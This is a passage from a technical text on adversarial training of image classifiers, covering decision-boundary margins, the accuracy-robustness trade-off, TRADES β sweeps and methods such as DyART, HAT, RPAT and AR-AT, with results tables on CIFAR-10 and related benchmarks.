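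The approximation fails if g bends within the budget. The slope of g can be gentle at a training image but steep two pixel steps away, which puts the boundary much closer than the formula suggests. A network like this can withstand FGSM but fail against PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step. Training against PGD penalises bends that lead to a wrong answer, so it should flatten the loss surface around each training point and push the boundary out of the surrounding ε-ball. For an ℓ∞ budget, this "ball" is a box, or a square when there are two features.

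In 2019 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues linked adversarial training to lower curvature. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary itself in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, they searched for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next. The boundary is therefore close in many directions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial examples were rare pockets in an otherwise safe neighbourhood.

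Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the images. The change needed to cross it became visible to a person at about the 20th direction in the adversarially trained network, but was still invisible at the 50th in the network with standard training. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, especially near the images. The two networks differed less in randomly chosen directions than in the directions the attack found. This pattern fits how the training works, since PGD only searches within ε of a training image and moves towards high loss. Changing the architecture had a much smaller effect than changing the training method.

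Adversarial training also changed which classes lay across the boundary from an image. Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong classes they reached from each image and computed their entropy, which measures how evenly mixed the classes were. Averaged over the ten classes, entropy rose from 1.52 to 1.70. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. On the whole, the robust network's wrong answers are therefore less likely to be classes that resemble the right one.

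*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes the same change in terms of the features a network uses. Standard training uses any feature that predicts the label, including brittle ones that a small perturbation can reverse, such as the second feature in the linear example. A network has no single weight to set to zero, but relying on a pattern that PGD can reverse within the budget raises the adversarial loss in the same way.

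Adversarial training does not always keep the decision boundary out of the boxes around training points. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, trained a network with TRADES on a two-dimensional problem and plotted its boundary, which passed through several of the ε-squares drawn around training points. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the class of the closest training example. The rule's boundary runs halfway between neighbouring points of opposite classes and stayed outside all the squares shown, without adversarial training.

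A short proof shows why the nearest-neighbour rule resists small perturbations. Suppose the closest training example of the correct class is at distance d from an input, and the closest one of any other class is more than d + r away. A perturbation of length r/2 can increase the first distance by at most r/2 and reduce the second by at most r/2, so the correct class stays closest. Training points have d = 0, so they are safe up to half the distance to the nearest point of another class. The rule is much less accurate than a network on new images, and Hagai and Weiss do not recommend using it on raw pixels. They argue that the classes were far enough apart for a robust boundary to exist, and that TRADES did not find it.

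### How researchers measure margins

Finding the exact point on a deep network's decision boundary nearest to an input takes an impractical amount of computation, so researchers use attacks to search for a nearby one. The distance to any point an attack finds on or just across the boundary is an upper bound on the margin, since a closer point may exist.

DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the shortest step to the approximate boundary, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, a single step gives the exact margin. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also uses linear approximations, but pulls each new point back towards the original input so the search ends near it.

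Both methods are slow, and several training schemes use substitutes, such as the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, or the score gap g(x). Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a larger score gap need not mean a larger margin. In the linear example, the weights (1, 5) have twice the score of (1, 0) but a third of the margin.

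Measured margins suggest that standard training brings the decision boundary closer to most of the data. Wu and Yu (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that standard training increases the smallest margin, which helps accuracy, while the average margin shrinks. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* that the average margin also shrinks under adversarial training, but later and less steeply. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from slowing the boundary's movement toward the data.

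### Some margins shrink during adversarial training

An average can hide a lot of movement in both directions. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves away from a single input. If x̂ is the boundary point closest to the input and θ′ is the rate at which the weights are changing, then under an ℓ∞ budget

speed = [∇_θ g(x̂, θ) · θ′] / (the sum of |∂g/∂xᵢ| at x̂)

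The numerator is the rate at which the true class's score rises relative to its rival's at x̂. If it is positive, x̂ is about to fall on the correct side of the boundary, and the margin grows. The denominator converts the change in score into a distance, as in the margin formula.

One experiment measured how a single adversarial update moved the decision boundaries of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using PGD-10 and ε = 8/255. The first network had started with standard training and had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The second had started with adversarial training and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. Each network was updated on a batch of training images. Among the images in that batch that were correctly classified with a margin below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

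The linear example can reproduce the effect with a second input of class +1, (0, 0.2), which also has a score of 1.0 and a margin of 0.167 under the weights (1, 5). One adversarial update averaged over both inputs changes the weights to about (1.027, 4.973). The first input's margin rises to 0.1685, and the second's falls to 0.1658. The second input's score depends entirely on the fragile feature, but the attack moves the input to (−0.2, 0), where that feature is zero. Its gradient therefore leaves the fragile feature's weight unchanged, while the first input's gradient lowers it.

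The experiment covers one update on one batch per network, and a margin that shrinks in one step can recover in the next. FAB may also have found boundary points that are only locally the closest. Still, the margin shrank for more than a quarter of the vulnerable images, which is too many to dismiss as noise in an otherwise steady movement of the boundary away from them.

Xu and colleagues' method, DyART, trains directly on the margins. It gives each input a loss of exp(−αR)/α, where R is the input's margin and α is a positive constant, and sets the loss to zero once R passes a threshold. The loss falls steeply at small margins and flattens out at larger ones, so the updates give more weight to the inputs closest to the boundary. Running FAB at every step would be too slow, so DyART uses a lower bound on the margin that is faster to compute. Xu and colleagues report better robustness than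 earlier defences over a range of perturbation budgets.

### Margins that grow too much

Adversarial training leaves some inputs too close to the decision boundary and others farther from it than necessary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it increases the margin along certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and argued that this lowers clean accuracy.

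If two training inputs from different classes lie 3ε apart, the boundary can pass anywhere in the middle third of the line between them and leave both inputs robust. If training pushes the boundary 2.5ε away from one input, it is only 0.5ε from the other, which is now vulnerable. If the boundary moves more than another 0.5ε in the same direction, the second input is misclassified even without an attack.

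Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli propose Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) as a remedy. It adds a third version of each training input at twice the adversarial perturbation, x + 2(x′ − x), where x′ is the PGD example. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains that these helper examples are meant to restrain the margin, using a network trained only on clean inputs as a guide. The helpers have labels that are wrong for the original image, so the loss falls when the network predicts the right class at distance ε and a different class at 2ε. This encourages the boundary to pass between the two. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness.

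Liang and colleagues blame the use of the same ε for every input. When they trained networks at increasing values of ε, robust accuracy rose by less each time while clean accuracy kept falling. They instead measure margins with DeepFool on a network already adversarially trained at 8/255, then use them to set ε for each input. The 40% of correctly classified inputs with the smallest margins get an ε equal to the largest margin in that group. The next 30% get their group's average margin, and the remaining correctly classified inputs get the smallest margin in theirs. They do not attack misclassified inputs, reasoning that there is no correct answer to defend. A second loss term keeps the scores on clean inputs close to those of a network trained at 6/255, whose boundary has moved less.

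This gives fragile inputs smaller perturbations, whereas DyART concentrates on widening those inputs' small margins. The two methods may be compatible, since the first changes the size of the perturbation and DyART changes how much weight each input gets.

### Are hard examples learned too little or too much?

Many researchers attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a decision boundary that bends around too many individual training points. They disagree about why this happens, but the usual explanation is that the model has not learned the hard adversarial examples well enough. Several methods therefore give these examples more emphasis in training. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to inputs near the boundary, and MART adds a penalty that is larger for inputs the model misclassifies.

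Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training does not under-learn hard examples. Adversarial training teaches a network to give nearly the same scores to an image x and its perturbed version x + δ. Wang and Liu reasoned that if hard examples were under-learned, these scores should change more on images where the attack succeeds than on images where it fails. They measured the mean squared difference between the clean and perturbed scores of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, separately for images that the network still classified correctly after perturbation and for those it misclassified.

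After standard training, random noise changed the scores much more on the failures than on the successes, as expected. Training on random noise narrowed this difference but did not reverse it. After PGD training, PGD-20 changed the scores less on the failures than on the successes. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with other architectures. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has over-learned the hard examples, becoming so insensitive to perturbations of them that it does not use information that could have helped it place the boundary better.

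Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) penalises scores that do not change evenly along the path from the clean input to the adversarial one. At the midpoint, the scores should be halfway between those at the two ends. The table gives some results of adding this penalty to existing methods, with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Dataset | Base method | Clean accuracy, without and with RPAT | AutoAttack accuracy, without and with RPAT |
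| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 82.9% → 83.2% | 46.7% → 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.7% → 80.0% | 47.6% → 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.9% → 75.4% | 46.7% → 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 56.6% → 58.2% | 25.0% → 24.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD training | 46.3% → 47.7% | 17.1% → 17.8% |

Most figures improve by one or two points at best, and MART's clean accuracy drops by 2.5 points. RPAT looks like a useful addition to plain PGD training, but its results are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it, because the penalty applies to every training image and not just the hard ones. Wang and Liu also show that RPAT makes the scores more nearly linear around each input, which could improve robustness whether or not the network had over-learned anything.

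The measurement has a problem because an attack succeeds when it changes the scores by more than the gap between the true class and its nearest rival. A shift of 0.6 makes the network misclassify an image with a gap of 0.5, while a larger shift of 2 leaves an image with a gap of 4 correctly classified. The first image fails because its gap was small to begin with, so one could equally say that the network learned it too little. The failures also include images that the network got wrong before any attack. With 82.9% clean accuracy and 50.6% under PGD-20, these make up about a third of all failures.

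Wang and Liu also did not measure the distance to the boundary in the input space, although their argument is about where the boundary lies. They infer it from the scores, the shortcut that Xu and colleagues warn against. Running FAB on the same images would test the claim directly. Both sides also assume that adversarial training makes the boundary more convoluted, which needs more support. Paiton and colleagues found that it makes the boundary flatter near the data. The boundary could still be more convoluted overall, but they did not measure its overall shape.

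Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that focusing on hard examples often does not improve robustness. In a comparison that Wang and Liu compiled for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT reached 37.7% under AutoAttack and MAIL 39.6%, while PGD training with weight averaging reached 49.9%. The numbers come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but ten points is a large gap. SOVR, which also targets hard examples, reached 49.4%, so such methods do not always fall far behind. It changes the loss for hard examples to increase their score gap, instead of just giving them more weight.

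Lee and colleagues found that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard images, which points to the same conclusion for a different reason. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* adds that there is a consistent subset of the training data that a given network cannot learn robustly, and that confident labels from a teacher network do harm there. A network can memorise such an image without learning anything robust from it. It may then have learned both "too much" and "too little" from the same image, because it learned the label but not features that carry over to new images.

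### Outside the trained budget

The adversarial loss depends only on points within ε of a training input, so it does not directly constrain the boundary beyond that distance. The boundary may be far away in one direction and just beyond ε in another, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy that Mądry and colleagues saw on MNIST when perturbations slightly exceeded the training ε.

Changing the norm also takes the attacker outside the box. Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs, and tested each classifier under two budgets: the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and an ℓ2 budget of 1.74. These are their average test accuracies:

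| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.74 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Standard training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| TRADES, tuned for each problem | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, trained under both budgets | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |

TRADES clearly wins under the budget it was tuned for but clearly loses under the other. Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 published CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and the nearest-neighbour rule beat almost all of them under the ℓ2 budget.

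The ℓ2 perturbations differ from those used in training by more than the slight change the paper describes. The radius of 1.74 reaches the corners of the ℓ∞ box and is more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 ball therefore contains the whole box, and an attacker can also use it to change three pixel values across the full brightness range. TRADES also did little better when training covered both budgets, which suggests that the size of the ℓ2 ball was as much of a problem as its unfamiliar shape.

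The standard-training row is also odd. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in most comparisons, but here TRADES has higher clean accuracy than standard training, so the standard networks were probably a weak baseline. Even so, the TRADES boundary lies within 1.74 of most test images in some direction that ℓ∞ training did not protect.

The boundary can be especially close along directions in which the training data never varies. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. In their main experiment, only one pixel in 25 came from the original image. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 with standard training rose from 90.5% to 95.6%, while its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 0.07% to zero.

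Bai and colleagues then reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after each attack, and accuracy returned to 88.1% under PGD-20 and 86.3% under AutoAttack. Nearly all the damage had come through these pixels, which carry no information. They conclude that the network had gained accuracy by building sharp boundaries along the inserted directions.

The margin formula offers a simpler explanation of the weakness. On clean data, a constant input acts like a bias, so standard training does not favour a small weight on it. With 24 of every 25 inputs constant, even modest weights on them can dominate the sum in the denominator. The link between the weakness and the accuracy gain is less certain. When Bai and colleagues doubled the image's width and height instead of multiplying them by five, clean accuracy was still 95.1%, but resetting the inserted pixels did not restore any accuracy under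 AutoAttack. The accuracy gain was nearly as large, but the weakness was no longer confined to the inserted pixels.

The recovered 86.3% is not a robust accuracy either, because the attack did not account for the reset. An attacker who knew about it would use the whole perturbation budget on the original pixels. Because robust accuracy was practically zero from the start, the experiment could hardly show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It does show how vulnerable a constant input can be. An intrusion detector could have the same weakness if a traffic feature never varies in the training data and an attacker can change it.

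## Why clean accuracy falls and how to set the balance

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether a better method could avoid that loss. Some of the evidence for the right label may be so easy for an attacker to reverse that no robust classifier can use it, in which case no amount of data would help. Another possible explanation is that the network has too few training examples to become both accurate and robust, and then more data or better training should recover the loss.

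### A problem with an unavoidable trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a problem in which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label.

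Suppose there are 100 weak features with mean 0.3y. The sign of any one of them matches the label only 62% of the time. Their average also has mean 0.3y, but its standard deviation is 1/√100, or 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label. Their average then has mean −0.3y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same budget can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

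There are compromises between the two. The classifiers in this table add c times the sign of the strong feature to the average of the weak ones, and predict the sign of the total.

| Weight c on the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (average only) | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 15.1% |
| 0.3 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.4 | 95.8% | 79.9% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

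Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier on this problem with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. The three middle rows of the table lie on this limit.

The number 19 is the ratio of inputs with a correct strong feature (95%) to inputs with a wrong one (5%). Shifting the weak features of an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature by −0.6 gives it exactly the same distribution as an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. No amount of training data would let a classifier tell the two apart, so classifying one correctly means misclassifying the other. Given the 19-to-1 ratio, giving up one point of clean accuracy on the rare inputs can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

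But the result depends on the budget. With ε = 0.1, the averaging classifier keeps 97.7% accuracy under attack and beats the strong feature on both measures. The budget of 0.6 is large relative to a strong feature of size 1 only because there are few weak features. With 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03y, a budget of 0.06 gives the same accuracies.

The proof shows that some problems have a built-in trade-off, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. As supporting evidence, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. People are an obvious counterexample, since they classify photographs well and don't notice changes of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on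 some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

### Are real images far enough apart?

If two inputs of different classes are less than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both, and whichever class the classifier assigns to that point, it is vulnerable on at least one of the two inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked how often this happens in four image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

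| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is above 2ε. MNIST would also pass at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. It measures the distance from an input to the full set of inputs in each class and picks the nearest class. As with the nearest-neighbour rule in the previous section, a change of size r leaves an input at most r from its own class and at least r from every other.

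The nearest-neighbour rule needs only the training set, whereas this classifier needs every possible image of every class. The theorem therefore guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but gives no way to learn it from 50,000 images. The theorem also applies to whole classes, while the measurements cover only samples, so two classes could come closer than 2ε in images too rare to have appeared in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such images would also be too rare to affect test accuracy much.

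The same measurement is useful for other datasets before training. In a table of network traffic, each record's nearest neighbour with a different label is easy to find. If many pairs are closer than 2ε, some loss is certain for that budget and set of features, whatever the training method.

Yang and colleagues point to poor generalisation to explain why adversarial training doesn't find a good classifier for CIFAR-10, if one exists. Their PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but 83.5% of clean test images. Under PGD-10 the gap was far wider, with about 93% accuracy on the training images and 43.5% on the test images.

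Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed these gaps. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.4% to 62.4%. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. TRADES at its highest setting gained 3.7 points under attack but almost nothing on clean images, while PGD training gained 1.7 points on clean images and lost a little robustness. All of these CIFAR-10 networks remained well below the 93.8% clean accuracy of standard training.

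### How too little data can cause the loss

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. Take a small regression problem where the true target is 1 × x₁ + 0 × x₂ and the training data contain nothing about either feature. A learner that uses the smallest weights that fit its data starts with (0, 0). After the point (1, 1) is added with its correct target of 1, the learner's weights become (0.5, 0.5).

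The extra example has halved the error in the first weight but made the second weight, which was right, wrong. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, centred on zero, and have variances of 1 and 10. The mean squared error on new inputs is 1 before the extra example and 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75 after it. If both variances were 1, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. A second, different example would determine both weights and reduce the error to zero in either case.

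Adversarial training adds many such examples, all close to the original inputs. They are correctly labelled, but they can force the model to fit local detail at the expense of the overall pattern. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this with a staircase-shaped target. Standard training on a few points fits a straight line, which is nearly right everywhere. Robust training has to fit the flat step around each training point, and it does badly between those points until there are enough of them to show the whole staircase.

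Those additional points don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a standard model trained on the labelled data labels a large unlabelled set, and adversarial training then uses both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noise-free linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled data, this never raises the clean error above that of the standard model. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and ε = 8/255.

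| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between them. But they also helped standard training. When both methods used the extra images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 points, from 96.4% to 91.8%. The drop was 7.9 points without the images, so the added data reduced it by less than half.

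Studies also appear to conflict on how the amount of labelled data affects clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Both patterns can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, against a weak attacker, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training can first grow with the amount of data and then shrink to nothing. Against an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the gap never closes.

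On the standard image benchmarks, the evidence suggests that clean accuracy falls because of too little data and imperfect training methods rather than an inherent limit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise. Someone with a fixed dataset and a small network still has to choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

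### TRADES: splitting the error in two

TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turns that choice into a single number. It starts from a simple count. An input on which the attacker succeeds is either misclassified already, or classified correctly but within ε of the decision boundary. So

robust error = natural error + boundary error

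Mądry and colleagues' network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error, measured with PGD-20, of 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%. Most of the failures were images that the network classified correctly before the attack but that lay too close to the decision boundary.

Reducing the total robust error is not always sensible. Zhang and colleagues give an example where inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of another stripe. A useless classifier that labels every input positive has a robust error of only 50%. These stripes lack the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues found in images.

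Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly, because each is a count of right and wrong answers, which stays constant until an answer changes. The derivation replaces both with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the prediction, and let φ be a loss such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is large for negative a and equals 1 at zero.

1. For the natural error, use the ordinary loss φ(f(x) · y). A standard result links a low value of this loss to a low error rate.
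2. For the boundary error, note that if the boundary is within ε of x, some allowed x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. Then f(x) · f(x′) ≤ 0, and φ of that product is at least 1.
3. The maximum of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ) over all allowed x′ is therefore at least 1 for every input counted in the boundary error, for any positive λ. Its average is an upper bound on that error.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use a loss L between predictions and move the constant outside as a weight:

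L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)), with β = 1/λ

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises changes in the predictions under attack, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Since the bound holds for every positive λ, the theory doesn't determine which β to use.

The training loop needs two changes. The attack now searches for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction on x, without using the label. The gradient of this difference is zero at x, so the search starts from x plus a little random noise. The weight update now uses both the clean and the altered input. Because the second term has no label, it can also be computed on unlabelled data. For the same reason, it makes a wrong prediction on a clean input more stable instead of correcting it.

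The logistic classifier from the hand-worked update shows what β does. The input is again (0.5, 0.1) with label +1 and ε = 0.2.

| Weights | Clean loss | Largest KL divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 5) | 0.313 | 0.162 | 0.475 | 1.286 |
| (1, 0) | 0.474 | 0.005 | 0.479 | 0.503 |

With β = 1, the loss is slightly lower for the weights (1, 5), which give a model that an attacker can fool. With β = 6, it is clearly lower for (1, 0), which give a robust model that is less confident on the clean input. The two losses are equal at a β of about 1.02.

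### Sweeping β and reading the curve

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, with ε = 0.031 and ten attack steps of 0.007. The table shows eight of them, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20. The last column is the robust accuracy gained since the row above divided by the clean accuracy lost.

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
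| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.3 |

Each added point of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy only slightly at first, but by much more at the end. The last three robust accuracies are within a point of each other, which is about the smallest difference a test set of 10,000 images can resolve, while clean accuracy is still falling by about a point per step.

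Which row is best depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a is the share of inputs that are adversarial and all mistakes are equally harmful, overall accuracy is (1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy. Moving down the table raises overall accuracy as long as the rate of exchange is above (1 − a)/a. When half of the inputs are adversarial, the threshold is 1 and the best row is β = 3, narrowly ahead of β = 2. The best row is β = 1 when 30% are adversarial and β = 0.2 when 20% are. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the calculation should give it ten times the weight, which requires separate error rates for each class.

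Separate rates for each class are useful in any case. Yang and colleagues point out that overall test accuracy hides what happens to small classes, so a model may misclassify almost every example of a rare class with little change in that figure.

A sweep on new data can follow these steps:

1. Fix the norm, ε, architecture, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, and choose values of β that double each time, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.
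2. Train one model at each value and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation data. Robust overfitting can otherwise distort the comparison.
3. Measure clean and robust accuracy on validation data, using a stronger attack than the one in training, and plot one against the other.
4. Discard any model that another model beats on both measures, and repeat the remaining runs near the chosen point with new random seeds.
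5. Use the test set once, for the final choice.

The trade-off varies by task and was slight on MNIST. With ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD-40 from 91.1% to 95.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

The attack used for the plot also matters. Zhang and colleagues' larger network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with β = 6, had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20. Using 1,000 attack steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy only to 56.4%, which suggests that running the same attack for longer makes little difference. In a later comparison of TRADES on the same architecture, with 84.3% clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 51.8%. New methods often claim gains of two or three points, which is less than the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results, so a PGD result alone can't confirm them.

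### Keeping hidden representations stable

That later comparison comes from *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024). Their method, AR-AT, penalises changes in the network's hidden representations (the intermediate results of its later layers) instead of its final predictions.

A plain penalty on the distance between the clean representation z and the attacked one z′ can reach zero in two ways. Training can move z′ towards z, which repairs the attacked representation, or move z towards z′, which damages the clean one. Waseda and colleagues found that moving z towards z′ works against the classification loss, so an update that lowers one loss raises the other. They call this gradient conflict, and with the plain penalty it affected more than 40% of the network's parameters.

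AR-AT treats z as a constant when it computes the gradient of the penalty, so only z′ moves. During training, it also uses separate batch-normalization layers for clean and attacked inputs, because their statistics differ. It adds a small network that predicts z from z′. The finished model keeps only the batch-normalization layers for attacked inputs and drops the small network, so neither adds anything at run time. The table shows the effect of each part for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

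| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain penalty | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| With z held constant | 82.5% | 45.2% |
| With separate batch normalization | 84.4% | 48.0% |
| With both | 85.5% | 49.3% |
| With both and the small prediction network | 87.2% | 49.3% |

Holding z constant removed most of the conflict, but on its own it made both accuracies worse. It helped only when combined with separate batch normalization. When Waseda and colleagues switched the complete model to its clean batch-normalization layers and left every other weight unchanged, clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, and accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

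The complete method also penalises several layers at once and automatically adjusts the balance between the clean and adversarial losses. The results below compare it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. LBGAT trains the network so that its predictions on attacked images match a standard network's predictions on clean ones.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
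| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 83.8% | 42.4% | 86.1% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 48.5% | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| LBGAT | 85.0% | 48.9% | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| AR-AT | 87.8% | 49.0% | 90.9% | 50.8% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.4% | 50.3% | 90.1% | 54.0% |

AR-AT still improves on TRADES when robustness is measured with AutoAttack, but the gain is in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is about the same on the smaller network and a point lower on the larger one. AR-AT leads on robustness for both networks only with weight averaging. The other methods in the table did not use weight averaging, which often helps them too.

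The PGD training baseline is also weak. Pang and colleagues' carefully tuned ResNet-18 reached 82.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% under AutoAttack, the latter six points higher than the baseline here. AR-AT still beats that network by about five points in clean accuracy without losing robustness. On CIFAR-100, AR-AT's ResNet-18 had 67.5% clean accuracy and 23.4% under AutoAttack, while TRADES had 54.7% and 23.6%. AR-AT depends on batch normalization, so it may not work unmodified on networks without it, such as transformers.

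### Projecting one gradient towards the other

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the conflict between the gradients of the clean loss and the adversarial loss. Many methods add these two gradients with fixed weights. When the gradients point in very different directions, the sum may not reduce either loss well.

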